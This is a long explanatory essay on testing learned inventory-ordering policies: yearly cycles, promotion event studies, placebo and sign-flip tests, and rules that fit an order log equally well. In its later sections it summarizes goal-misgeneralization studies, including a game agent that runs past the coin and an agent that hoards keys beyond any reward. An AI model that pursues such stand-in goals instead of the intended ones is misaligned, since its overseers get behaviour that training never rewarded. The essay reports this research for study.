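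Neale and Willems estimate that the landslide effect lowers service by an average of ten percentage points at a representative company. They recommend basing safety stock on forecasts for the preceding lead time. Many practitioners find this logic counterintuitive at first, they report, so practitioners' intuition may be an unreliable standard for checking a policy. A check that enforced 3.1 days of forward coverage would flag the correct policy twice a year, once for holding only 1.7 days of coming demand as the season begins and again for holding 5.6 days as it ends. Adjusting the policy until it passed would bring back the landslide effect.

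Experience is still worth considering. In JD.com's promotion study, experts' orders corrected a network that stocked too little. Buyers also know things the formula leaves out, such as which supplier closes for a fortnight in August. But if a policy learned from past decisions, its agreement with expectations drawn from those same decisions is weak evidence.

It helps to record the reason for each expectation. If an expectation follows from delivery times, a failure is a fault unless a listed exception applies. An expectation from inventory theory, like those Maggiar and colleagues used, is only as reliable as the theory's fit to the business. An expectation that rests only on the chain's past practice is better treated as an alternative policy. When the learned policy departs from it, the team can run both through the simulator and compare their costs, though the simulator may share the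 learned policy's errors. Ideally, the person who writes the expectations knows the products, had no part in building the model and hasn't yet seen its orders.

### Five predictions for the chocolates

The predictions below assume weekly orders, a two-week lead time and a forecast that already includes the season or promotion when the policy places the relevant order. The season runs from week 48 to week 52. All five predictions exclude products for which the larger orders would exceed a supplier limit, and products the chain will drop within ten weeks. The margins are judgements, and a chain with noisier forecasts would need wider ones.

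| Decision variable and direction | Timing | Size | Further scope and exceptions | The prediction fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-up-to level rises for the season | First rise in week 46 | From 344 to 439, then to 620 by week 48 | None | The first rise comes in week 47 or later, or the total rise by week 48 is outside 220–330 boxes |
| Order rises for the season | Week 46 | From about 100 to about 194 | Not if stock on hand and on order already exceeds 292 boxes before ordering | More than 5 of 100 products with the same demand pattern have orders below 147 |
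| Order-up-to level falls at the end of the season | First fall in week 51 | From 620 to 530, then to 439 in week 52 | Not if a January promotion is in the plan | The level is still above 530 in week 52 |
| Order-up-to level in inventory days stays flat, using the average forecast for the weeks covered | Weeks 40 to 50 | About 24 days throughout | Only if the standard deviation stays near 20% of the mean | The figure moves by more than 2 days; the team then looks for the cause before calling it a fault |
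| Order-up-to level rises for a one-week promotion in week 30 that adds 80 boxes | Orders of weeks 28, 29 and 30 | From 344 to 439 | Not if another promotion falls in weeks 28 to 33 | The rise starts after week 28, is outside 75–115 boxes, or persists in week 31 |

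## Testing recorded decisions for yearly cycles and promotion responses

Once a buyer has written down her predictions, she can compare them with the log of past orders. The log can support only the pattern claim, and only weakly if it covers few years or few promotions. Because demand is seasonal, the log can also make a policy that doesn't account for seasons look as if it does.

### Four ways to look for a yearly cycle

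The simplest way to check for a yearly cycle is a same-month plot. The buyer draws one line per year, with January to December along the bottom, and sees whether the lines rise and fall together. The plot shows details that a single statistic would hide, such as a year when the supplier failed. But people see cycles too easily. Vaughan, Uttley and colleagues (2016), in *False periodicities in quasar time-domain surveys*, recall a 1978 warning that people readily see "three-cycle" patterns in random series.

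Autocorrelation at one year measures how closely each year resembles the next. For monthly orders x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

r₁₂ = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁₂ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

The numerator includes only months for which the log also covers the same month a year later. In a 17-month log like JD.com's, the numerator has five terms and the denominator has 17, so even a policy that repeated itself perfectly would typically score only about 0.3. An ordinary correlation across the five pairs of months avoids this problem, but it has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With two full years of data, which give twelve pairs, the threshold drops to 0.58.

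Both thresholds assume that months are independent, and they usually aren't. Stock levels drift, so a high February tends to follow a high January. Suppose a product has no seasonal pattern, but its orders drift steadily up or down from January to May each year. The correlation between two such years is close to +1 if they drift in the same direction and close to −1 otherwise, so about half of these products would pass. If the whole business is growing, most would pass.

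A single month can also produce a high correlation. If orders are flat except for a large order every November, twelve pairs of months give a correlation near 1, but this shows only that two Novembers were alike.

Another method is to fit a smooth wave to the orders by regression. For weekly orders the equation is

xₜ = C + A cos(2πt/52) + B sin(2πt/52) + error

The height of the wave is √(A² + B²), and A and B together also give the date of its peak, which the other statistics don't. A single wave fits ice cream well because its sales rise and fall gradually, but the best-fitting wave captures only 21% of the seasonal variance for the chocolates, which sell 180 boxes a week in weeks 48 to 52 and 100 in every other week. Adding four more pairs of terms, with periods from 26 weeks down to 10.4, raises the figure to 78%, but a more flexible curve also fits random bumps more closely.

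Seasonal strength makes no assumption about the shape of the season. A program first splits the series into a slow trend T, a repeating season S and a remainder R, usually with a smoothing method called STL. *It's TIME* (2026), which presents a benchmark for forecasting models, then defines the strength as

F = max(0, 1 − Var(R)/Var(S + R))

A value near 1 means that the season accounts for almost all the variation left after the trend is removed. The value is floored at zero because the season and the remainder sometimes move in opposite directions, which can make Var(S + R) smaller than Var(R). *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) classifies values above 0.75 as high and values below 0.25 as low.

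These cut-offs are much too low for a short log. The simplest decomposition removes no trend and uses each month's average as its seasonal value. With purely random orders, it gives a seasonal strength of about 0.19 after five years, 0.31 after three and 0.48 after two. After 17 months the strength is 0.69, because seven calendar months occur only once, so their averages equal their single values and leave no remainder. Standard software may return no number for a very short series, as *GIFT-Eval* (2024) notes for some yearly data.

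A strong seasonal pattern can also change shape from year to year, so *It's TIME* includes a separate measure of how consistently the shape repeats. This measure also needs several years of data.

### Why more products do not add years

When a chain has one short log for each of thousands of products, the logs are not independent pieces of evidence, because they all cover the same months. A hot May, a port strike or a company-wide drive to cut stock affects many products at once, and so does retraining the network that orders for all of them.

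If N products have month-to-month noise with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

Only the second term shrinks as N grows. With a correlation of only 0.1, an average over 5,000 products is no more precise than one over 10 independent products. If something unusual happened last May, it appears in all 5,000 logs, and telling whether it was seasonal requires data from another May.

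In sales data from Corporación Favorita, an Ecuadorian retailer, the average of about 33,000 weekly sales series has large spikes around Christmas and another after the earthquake of April 2016. An analyst with only the 2016 data would see an April peak across thousands of products and could easily mistake it for a yearly pattern.

Astronomers face a similar problem with quasars, the bright centres of distant galaxies, whose light varies irregularly. Vaughan and colleagues re-examined one quasar in which another group, after searching 243,486 of them, had reported a cycle of about five years from roughly ten years of data. They compared a sine wave with a random process that drifts and gradually returns to its average. The data favoured the random process by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, even though the quasar's brightness looks like a wave. Among other things, the sine wave could not reproduce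 the different heights of the two peaks.

They also simulated 100,000 series from each of two random processes that contain no cycle. Between one and two in every thousand looked convincingly periodic, and most of these false cycles repeated fewer than three times. In a preliminary test with true sine waves, they found it hard to tell the wave from random drift when the data covered fewer than two cycles, but fairly easy with about five.

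A retailer knows in advance that the cycle should last a year, so she doesn't have to search over many possible lengths as the astronomers did. Three or four years of orders may therefore be enough to detect a strong seasonal cycle. But if she tests 10,000 products separately at the 5% level, she should expect about 500 apparent cycles even if none exists.

Vaughan and colleagues also object to tests that compare a series with independent noise. When a series is already known to drift, a small p-value only rejects an assumption that nobody held. A fairer test compares the real orders with simulated ones that drift as much but have no seasonal pattern.

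### Lining up orders around promotions

Promotions happen more than once a year and on irregular dates, so the tests for a yearly cycle don't suit them. The buyer numbers the weeks around each promotion, with week 0 as the week it starts, and averages the orders for each numbered week across promotions. Economists call this an event study. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) uses the term for a difference-in-differences design in which units receive a treatment at different dates.

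The comparison needs products that resemble the promoted ones in category, season and lead time but were not on promotion. For promotion j and week k, let P be the average order for the promoted products and U the average for the unpromoted ones. The response is

D(j, k) = [P(j, k) − P(j, base)] − [U(j, k) − U(j, base)]

where "base" stands for the average over a few ordinary weeks beforehand. The subtraction removes whatever affected both groups, such as a general increase in orders before a public holiday.

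Inventory theory gives the expected values of D. In the chocolate example, with a lead time of two weeks and a one-week promotion that adds 80 boxes to sales, a correct policy orders 194 boxes in week −2 instead of 100, so the response is +94. Orders then return to 100. In week +1 the chain must replace 180 boxes of sales, but its target has dropped back by 94, so it orders only 86. A correct policy therefore shows a larger order one lead time before the promotion and a slightly smaller one afterwards.

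The base weeks have to come before any build-up. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (2025) treats reactions before an event, known as anticipation, as a violation of the usual assumptions, but the buyer is looking for these reactions. If she used weeks −2 and −1 as her base, the base average would be 147 boxes, and a correct policy would seem to cut its orders when the promotion began. Weeks −8 to −5 would be a safer base for the chocolates.

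She also has to check that the two groups moved together during the earlier weeks. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* recommends an equivalence test, which requires the data to show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. The buyer might set the margin at 10 boxes, which is small compared with a response of 94. Analysts often accept that the groups moved together if the confidence intervals for those weeks include zero, but the paper rejects this as statistically invalid because an interval can include zero simply by being wide.

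Promotions can still distort the comparison in two ways. A promotion may draw customers away from the unpromoted products, which exaggerates the response. Chains also often promote overstocked goods, so order-up-to levels are again a safer measure than orders.

### Placebo dates

A response of +94 is convincing only if the same calculation rarely gives a number that large on dates without a promotion. The buyer can check this by repeating the calculation on such dates, called placebo dates.

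Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) showed economists the value of this check in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* They assigned made-up laws at random to American states and used standard methods to estimate each law's effect on women's wages. A sound test at the 5% level should find an effect for about 5% of such laws. The standard methods found one for up to 45%, because they did not account for the similarity between wages in one year and the next. Weekly orders are also similar from one week to the next, so a conventional margin of error around a promotion response is likely to be too narrow.

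Bertrand and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to compare the real effect with the placebo effects. Suppose the log contains five promotions. The buyer draws five placebo dates and computes their average response, and does this 999 times. If b of the placebo averages are at least as large as the average for the real promotions, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000.

The placebo dates should resemble the real ones in season and day of the week, and their windows should not overlap with a real promotion's build-up. A year with six promotions and an eight-week window around each may have almost no such dates, and drawing the same few a thousand times doesn't add evidence. Dates from other years can help. *Randomization Inference for Before-and-After Studies with Multiple Units* (2024), a study of a criminal procedure reform in Uruguay, includes comparisons around placebo adoption dates in additional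 years and with windows of different lengths.

If a chain ran a promotion in only some regions, the buyer can also keep the real date and pretend that the promotion ran in the other regions. In *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, Hagemann (2018) develops a test of this kind and finds that it performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups.

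With enough placebo dates, even one promotion can give a small p-value. That would show that orders around the promotion were unusual, but not that the promotion was the reason, since the supplier may have announced a price rise for the same week. Only testing more promotions can make such a coincidence an unlikely explanation.

### Why the number of promotions matters

A promotion may cover 500 products in 50 shops, which gives 25,000 responses. But they share one date, one marketing plan and one set of forecasts, so the buyer should average them into one number for the whole promotion. Adding products makes that average more precise but doesn't show how the policy behaves at the next promotion.

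The sign-flip test works with these few numbers. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024), in *Randomization Inference*, explain the general idea with an experiment by the statistician Ronald Fisher. A colleague claimed she could tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared eight cups, four of each kind, in random order. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so someone just guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70.

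The test for promotions varies the sign of each response. If the policy doesn't react to promotions, a response of +60 boxes should be as likely as one of −60. The buyer calculates the average response, then recalculates it for every combination of plus and minus signs. With q promotions there are 2^q combinations, and the one-sided p-value is the share of them whose average is at least as large as the observed average.

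Suppose five promotions gave responses of 90, 60, 110, 20 and 75 boxes. All are positive, so flipping the sign of any of them lowers the average. Only the real combination of signs, out of 32 possible, gives an average that high, so p is 1/32, or 0.031. If the fourth response had been −20, two combinations would give at least the real average, the real one and the one with all plus signs. That one small negative response would raise p to 2/32, or 0.063, which misses the 5% level.

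With four promotions, the one-sided p-value can't go below 1/16, or 0.063, however large the responses are. A two-sided test needs more promotions, because the combination with all signs reversed counts as equally extreme. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* that the two-sided version can't detect anything at the 10% level with four or fewer groups and needs six at the 5% level. The buyer may use the one-sided version only if she wrote down the direction before looking at the data.

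The test also assumes that, without any effect, the responses are symmetric around zero. Orders are often asymmetric. For example, if a supplier delivers only full pallets, most weekly orders may be zero and a few very large. Ritzwoller and colleagues point out that such a test is exact only under symmetry and otherwise relies on large samples, and five promotions are a small sample. Subtracting the orders for matched products helps a good deal, because if the orders for both groups have the same skewed distribution, the difference between them is symmetric.

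The promotions must also be independent of each other. Two sales a week apart share most of their build-up, so the buyer should treat them as one event. A promotion with no suitable unpromoted products of its own should also be combined with another. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) handles groups that can't yield an estimate alone by merging them with others. Each merger reduces q, so a chain with six promotions may have only four after merging.

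### A policy that only reorders what it sold

A policy can pass most of these tests for a yearly cycle without any information about the season. For example, if a policy keeps the same order-up-to level all year, each order only replaces last week's sales, so when customers buy more in December, the policy orders more too.

The table compares this naive policy with the correct one for the chocolates. The naive policy keeps its level at 620 boxes all year. This is enough for the season, and sales match the forecast.

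| Week | Sales | Correct policy's order | Naive policy's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 46 | 100 | 194 | 100 |
| 47 | 100 | 191 | 100 |
| 48 | 180 | 190 | 100 |
| 49 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 50 | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| 51 | 180 | 90 | 180 |
| 52 | 180 | 89 | 180 |
| 1 | 100 | 86 | 180 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

On a monthly chart, the naive policy may even look better than the correct one. If weeks 45 to 48 count as November and weeks 49 to 52 as December, sales are 480 boxes in November and 720 in December. The naive policy orders 400 and 720, so its orders peak in the same month as sales. The correct policy orders 675 and 539, and a manager might well think its orders were wrong for Christmas.

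These statistics barely distinguish the correct policy from the naive one. If weekly sales vary randomly by 20% of their mean, the seasonal strength of the orders over a long log is about 0.58 for the correct policy and 0.53 for the naive one. For each policy, the expected correlation between one year's weekly orders and the next year's equals the seasonal strength. A buyer who saw only the naive policy's 0.53 would have no reason to suspect that it ignores the calendar.

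The correct policy starts its large orders two weeks before sales rise, while the naive policy starts them one week after. The buyer can measure this difference by correlating orders with sales at different time lags, such as sales two weeks later and sales one week earlier.

Testing the timing of orders on a single product can be misleading, because the correct policy also replaces whatever customers unexpectedly bought the week before. For one product, the policy's orders have a correlation of 0.55 with sales two weeks later and 0.56 with sales one week earlier, so the test doesn't show which of them drives the orders. Adding products doesn't add years of data, but averaging across 100 products whose random variation is unrelated removes most of this noise. The correct policy's orders then have a correlation of 0.98 with sales two weeks later and 0.22 with sales one week earlier, compared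 with 0.33 and 1.00 for the naive policy.

A gradual season is harder to test. If sales follow a smooth yearly wave, naive orders that lag sales by one week still have a correlation of 0.99 with current sales. The naive and correct policies' orders are three weeks apart, yet their correlation is still 0.94. Monthly totals would hide most of that gap, so the test needs weekly or daily data.

The best safeguard is to run the naive policy through a simulator with the same recorded demand and lead times, and apply every test to both policies. The learned policy's seasonal strength matters only as far as it exceeds the naive policy's. In the promotion test with a two-week lead time, the naive policy shows no response in week −2 and a response of +80 in week +1, when a correct policy orders less than usual.

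The simulation should include stockouts, because they weaken the seasonal pattern in a naive policy's orders. Suppose the policy's fixed level were 344 boxes, the right amount for an ordinary week, and customers didn't wait for missing goods. Even if demand matched the forecast exactly, the policy would lose sales of 312 of the 900 boxes that customers wanted in the five weeks. Its weekly orders would be 100 boxes, except for two weeks at 144.

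### Policies trained without a Christmas

An experiment with the Favorita data shows how learned policies can acquire a yearly pattern in this way. Maggiar and colleagues used the first 42 weeks of 2013, with the first 16 supplying only a sales history and the remaining 26 used for training. This period did not include Christmas, and the networks received no information about the time of year, such as the date or a countdown to Christmas.

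The researchers drew 200 training sets at each of five sizes (100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 products). On every set they trained one policy in the ordinary way and another with a structural penalty, which penalizes the policy during training when its order reacts to stock in a way that inventory theory rules out. They tested the resulting 2,000 policies on 30,000 products from January 2014 onwards, a period that included three Christmases and the earthquake. The lead time was five weeks.

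In a plot for one of the larger training sets, both policies bought large quantities immediately after each Christmas ran down their stock, and did the same after the earthquake. Maggiar and colleagues find these reactions sensible. They are right for their purpose, because they deliberately made Christmas a shock to see how well the policies recovered from it.

With a lead time of five weeks, stock for Christmas Day has to be on order by about 20 November, and orders placed after Christmas arrive around the end of January or later. A surge in orders after Christmas is therefore too late for the season, but if it happened every year, summed over 30,000 products, it would look like a clear annual cycle on a same-month plot. Someone who saw only the orders could easily conclude, wrongly, that the policies had anticipated Christmas. The policies reacted in the same way to the earthquake, which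 no policy could have anticipated. In both cases, a fall in stock was enough to trigger the purchases.

Some of the ordinary policies failed badly later on. One, trained on 1,000 products, held more stock than its penalised counterpart from the start. After the earthquake it entered a loop in which its purchases and stock both kept growing. The researchers examined how a policy trained on that many products ordered one item at different stock levels. Within the usual range of 0 to about 300 units, it behaved almost exactly like the penalised policy. Above that, its orders were "essentially 'noise'", because its training had never included so much stock. It could therefore keep buying when the warehouse was full, which pushed stock even further beyond the levels covered in training.

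The average reward per period, Maggiar and colleagues' measure of profit after inventory costs, shows how rare and how large such failures were.

| Products in training | Mean of 200 ordinary policies | Median of ordinary policies | Median of penalised policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4.37 billion | 2,119.28 | 2,133.85 |
| 1,000 | −734,986.85 | 2,198.36 | 2,199.62 |
| 10,000 | 2,232.40 | 2,240.17 | 2,240.19 |

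With 1,000 products, the typical ordinary policy earned almost as much as the typical penalised one, but the ordinary policies' mean reward was about −735,000. A single policy with an average reward of −147 million could cause this if the other 199 were normal. With 10,000 products, the mean was close to the median, so larger training sets largely removed the problem in this test.

The penalty improved the median by 0.69% with 100 products, 0.15% with 500, 0.06% with 1,000 and 0.01% with 5,000, and made almost no difference with 10,000. Its main benefit was to prevent very poor results. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because the means published for the penalised policies with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 products are identical to the medians for the ordinary policies, which is probably a copying error. However, a histogram for the sets of 1,000 products shows that the penalised policies'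 results lie closer together and that fewer of them are very poor.

The penalty applied only to how the policies reacted to stock, so it gave them no information about Christmas. The penalised policies were safer, but they still bought after the spike each year, as late as the unpenalised ones.

The runaway policy shows why the period a log covers matters to a buyer. Its loop began after the earthquake, so a log that ended in March 2016 would have missed the failure, despite including two Christmases and the purchases that followed them.

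### A policy told how many weeks remain until Christmas

In a second experiment, Maggiar and colleagues gave a network 32 weeks of sales history and the number of weeks left until Christmas. They trained it on 52 weeks, which included one Christmas, and compared it with a more traditional system. That system used a second network with the same inputs to forecast the next week's demand, then used the forecast to set an order-up-to level.

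The forecasts reflected the Christmas peak and smaller peaks about every four weeks, which the researchers attribute to paydays. The directly trained policy still earned 0.62% more over the 85 weeks before the earthquake and 0.85% more over all 156 weeks of the test.

It did so with less stock than the traditional system. Its target was consistently lower, and the difference in stock was greatest around Christmas. The traditional system's calculation covered only one week at a time, so it left out the cost of holding unsold Christmas stock in January. A manager who preferred the system with the larger Christmas build-up would have chosen the less profitable one.

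The lower stock did not clearly hurt customers. Over the 85 weeks, the average chance that a product stayed in stock fell slightly, from 85.93% to 85.65%. The average weighted toward periods of high demand rose from 79.31% to 79.60%.

This experiment can't show whether a policy orders early enough for a long lead time, because the goods arrived in the same week as the order. The policy had to raise its target for Christmas week before that week's sales were known, but it never had to order a month ahead. The training data also included only one Christmas, so the network could not distinguish what happens every December from what was peculiar to 2013.

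Comparing the two Favorita experiments doesn't show what the countdown contributed either, because the second experiment also had a shorter lead time, a longer sales history and twice as many weeks of training. Maggiar and colleagues did not train a version of the second experiment's policy without the countdown.

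## Why matching decisions do not identify the rule

The Favorita network that received a countdown to Christmas had trained on only one December. More years of data would have helped, but extra years show which rule a policy follows only if the candidate rules lead to different orders in those years. For example, the date of Chinese New Year moves from year to year, so a rule tied to the holiday and a rule tied to a fixed calendar date can lead to different orders.

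### Three rules for one festival

Suppose a chain sells gift boxes of nuts that take seven days to arrive. Customers usually start buying them two weeks before the festival. Three policies each place one large order a year:

- The date rule orders on 27 January.
- The festival rule orders 14 days before the festival date in the promotion plan.
- The sales rule orders on the day sales start to rise.

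The festival dates below are real, but the dates when sales start to rise are invented. In 2026 customers start buying four days earlier than usual.

| Year | Festival | Sales start to rise | Date rule orders | Festival rule orders | Sales rule orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 February | 27 January | 27 January | 27 January | 27 January |
| 2025 | 29 January | 15 January | 27 January | 15 January | 15 January |
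| 2026 | 17 February | 30 January | 27 January | 3 February | 30 January |

The log for 2024 fits all three rules. In 2025, the order is placed twelve days later under the date rule than under the other two, and the boxes arrive on 3 February, five days after the festival. So two years of logs are enough to tell the date rule from the other two.

The festival rule and the sales rule still agree in 2025, because customers' buying moved with the festival. They differ in 2026 only because customers started buying early. If customers always started exactly 14 days before the festival, checking more years would never distinguish the two rules. Infrequent ordering can also hide the difference. If the chain can order only on Wednesdays, both rules order on 4 February 2026.

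The buyer cannot tell from a sale with a fixed date whether a policy follows the date rule or the festival rule. Fourteen days before Double 11 is always 28 October, so a policy following either rule would order on that day every year. To distinguish them, she would need an event whose date changes from year to year, or she would have to change the plan herself and run the policy again.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper on agents that learn to play small computer games, calls a game level "distinguishing" if the intended goal and a stand-in for it require different behaviour. The 2025 festival distinguishes the date rule from the festival rule, but not the festival rule from the sales rule. The buyer therefore has to name the rules she wants to tell apart before she can judge whether her log is long enough.

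### Why more data may not help

For any finite log, many rules match every recorded decision but disagree in situations the log doesn't cover. Suppose 20 yes-or-no facts describe the situation on each ordering day, which makes 1,048,576 possible situations. If the log covers 1,000 of them, a rule can match every recorded decision and still do anything in the other 1,047,576. Most such rules are absurd, and no training method is likely to produce them, but a network could easily learn a few, and those are the practical problem.

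The simplest rule that fits the log may not be the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example. The training inputs are all strings of up to four zeros and ones, and only 01 and 0011 count as correct. Most people would guess the rule is "some zeros, then the same number of ones", which would also accept 000111. A list of the two correct strings fits the training inputs just as well, and it can be shorter than the general rule. Similarly, the date rule is simpler than the festival rule because it doesn't need the promotion plan.

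Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study attempts to work out a reward function, the score that a decision-maker is trying to maximise, from data such as an expert's decisions. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, they point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, however much data there is.

The supermarket coffee's order-up-to level was 382 packs because a missed sale cost nine times as much as a leftover pack. That level gave a 90% chance of lasting until the next delivery. Suppose one buyer wants the lowest cost and another wants 90% availability at any cost. They place identical orders every week, whatever happens to demand, so nobody can tell from this period's order log which rule a buyer follows. If the cost of a leftover pack doubles, the first buyer lowers her level to about 370 packs and the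 second stays at 382.

### Networks with the same score and different habits

Training may produce any of several rules that fit. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. Which model the firm gets then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting parameters.

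Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, so they can't distinguish β = 1.2 with D = 1 from β = 0.25 with D = 20, which both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. In the standard model, however, 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 48% in the second.

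Another of their examples, from hospitals, is closer to the date rule. A network predicts acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 patients. Doctors diagnose the condition from a blood test that most patients routinely have in the morning. Patients who need closer monitoring often have extra tests at other times. The time of a test is therefore related to the risk, but mostly because of how the hospital works.

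D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of this network, using three designs with five random seeds each. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.59 and 36.61 on the same measure of accuracy. They then shifted the recorded times of all the data, and in a further experiment also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread further apart. In two networks that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

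Kidney function varies over the day, so a network that uses the time isn't necessarily wrong. But in a preliminary test, a version trained without the timestamps did just as well on ordinary data. The networks had learned to rely on the time when they didn't need to, and how much they relied on it depended partly on the seed. Two ordering networks trained on the same log could likewise differ in how much they rely on the date, and their accuracy on ordinary weeks would not show the difference.

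Choosing the most accurate network may not help much. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using a different selection of closely related genetic variants. All performed similarly on British patients, but the models' rankings on British and non-British patients were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

### The agent that ran past the coin

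*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) found the same ambiguity in agents trained by reward. In the computer game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only source of points. A program generates new levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

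The trained agent reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its behaviour in training was consistent with both "get the coin" and "move right".

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The date rule's 2025 order is a similar failure, since the chain gets the right number of boxes on the wrong day. To distinguish this failure from an agent getting stuck, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also scores its agents on the stand-in goal and on levels where the stand-in and rewarded goals require the same behaviour. A buyer who finds a festival that went badly in the log can ask whether the policy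 placed a well-sized order on the wrong date or ordered erratically.

The agent could have been following the rule "move right" or heading for the wall. Further experiments favoured "move right". It is therefore easier to show that a policy doesn't follow the intended rule than to find out which rule it does follow.

A success rate can hide a failure to learn the intended rule. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even an agent that ignores the coin runs into it quite often on its way through the level. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

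Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins and so distinguished between the possible rules. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level, and found this was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. These results are encouraging for a chain whose training data include several Chinese New Years.

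This variation may not be enough, though. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a mouse learned to find cheese in a maze. They varied the cheese's position within an area in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept using location as a cue until that area was quite large. Chinese New Year moves only within a period of about a month, so a policy may still use the calendar date as a cue for the holiday.

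The kind of variety in the data also matters. CoinRun's training levels had many different layouts, but the agent still ignored the coin. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Its training prompts linked particular tokens, the units of text a model processes, with certain roles, and its test prompts reversed those links. When the link in training was complete, models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, but models with a larger vocabulary passed. Variety in other respects is sometimes enough, but a buyer can't assume that thousands of products will make up for promotions that always fall on the same date.

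A policy can also learn to pursue for its own sake something that was only a means to reward in training. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. An ordering policy trained during shortages could similarly learn to acquire as much stock as possible.

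### How training history affects the choice

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether it was possible to predict which goal an agent would adopt. They trained 108 agents in mazes that each contained one object to reach, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on only one object, and the other 96 then trained on a second. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had never rewarded choosing one object over another.

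The agents' choices were still fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents also kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second stage, even for colours and shapes that the second object didn't have. When the two objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

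JD.com's network also went through several training stages, from forecasting to imitation to reinforcement learning. If the maze results apply to such networks, two of them could place the same orders in ordinary weeks but different orders during an unusual promotion because their early training differed. A buyer who knows the training history therefore has evidence that the log doesn't contain. Brown and Young's method predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training tasks with good accuracy, but they describe their setting as a toy one, and nobody has shown that the method would work for an ordering system.

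The preferences also vary between experiments. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned the colour. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour. In both studies, agents could solve the training tasks using either colour or shape, and different networks and mazes led to different preferences.

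### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

The philosopher W. V. Quine describes a similar problem with people in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagines two systems of English grammar that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first system, boys at another school learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both systems fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly, but each system guides, or causally shapes, the speech of only the boys who learned it.

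For Quine, a rule guides someone's behaviour only if that person knows the rule and can state it. A network that outputs only an order quantity can't state a rule, so no rule guides it in this sense. The rule claim is weaker. It requires the network's computation to follow the rule, whether or not anything states it. Quine was wary of this middle ground. He took Noam Chomsky and his followers to hold that native speakers unconsciously follow one of two equivalent grammars, and he asked what evidence could show which one. He argued that any answer had to refer to how speakers would behave in observable circumstances, and had to involve more than which sentences they accept.

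The date rule and the festival rule for the gift boxes would lead to different orders if the festival moved, so observing the orders in that case can show which rule the network follows. But two networks could always place the same orders even if one subtracted 14 days from the festival date and the other looked up the order date in a table with a correct entry for every possible festival date. This difference matters little to the chain unless it plans to retrain the network.

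People who build simulation models draw a related distinction. Barlas (1994), in *Model validation in System Dynamics*, discusses models that are meant to explain how a system produces its behaviour over time. He separates three kinds of test:

- Direct structure tests compare each equation with what people know about the real system, without running the model.
- Structure-oriented behaviour tests run the model under unusual conditions, such as extreme values, and check whether it reacts as the real system would.
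- Behaviour pattern tests compare the model's output with the real system's trends, cycles and time lags.

Barlas runs the pattern tests last because he thinks they are informative only once there is enough confidence in the model's structure. A model must show "right behavior for the right reasons", so a critic can refute it by showing that one equation conflicts with a known causal relationship, even if the output matches perfectly.

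Same-month plots and event studies are behaviour pattern tests. Direct structure tests should come first, but they are hard to apply to a neural network because no buyer can check each of the 0.93 million parameters in JD.com's policy against what she knows. Structure-oriented tests are still possible, because they only require running the policy under conditions the tester chooses.

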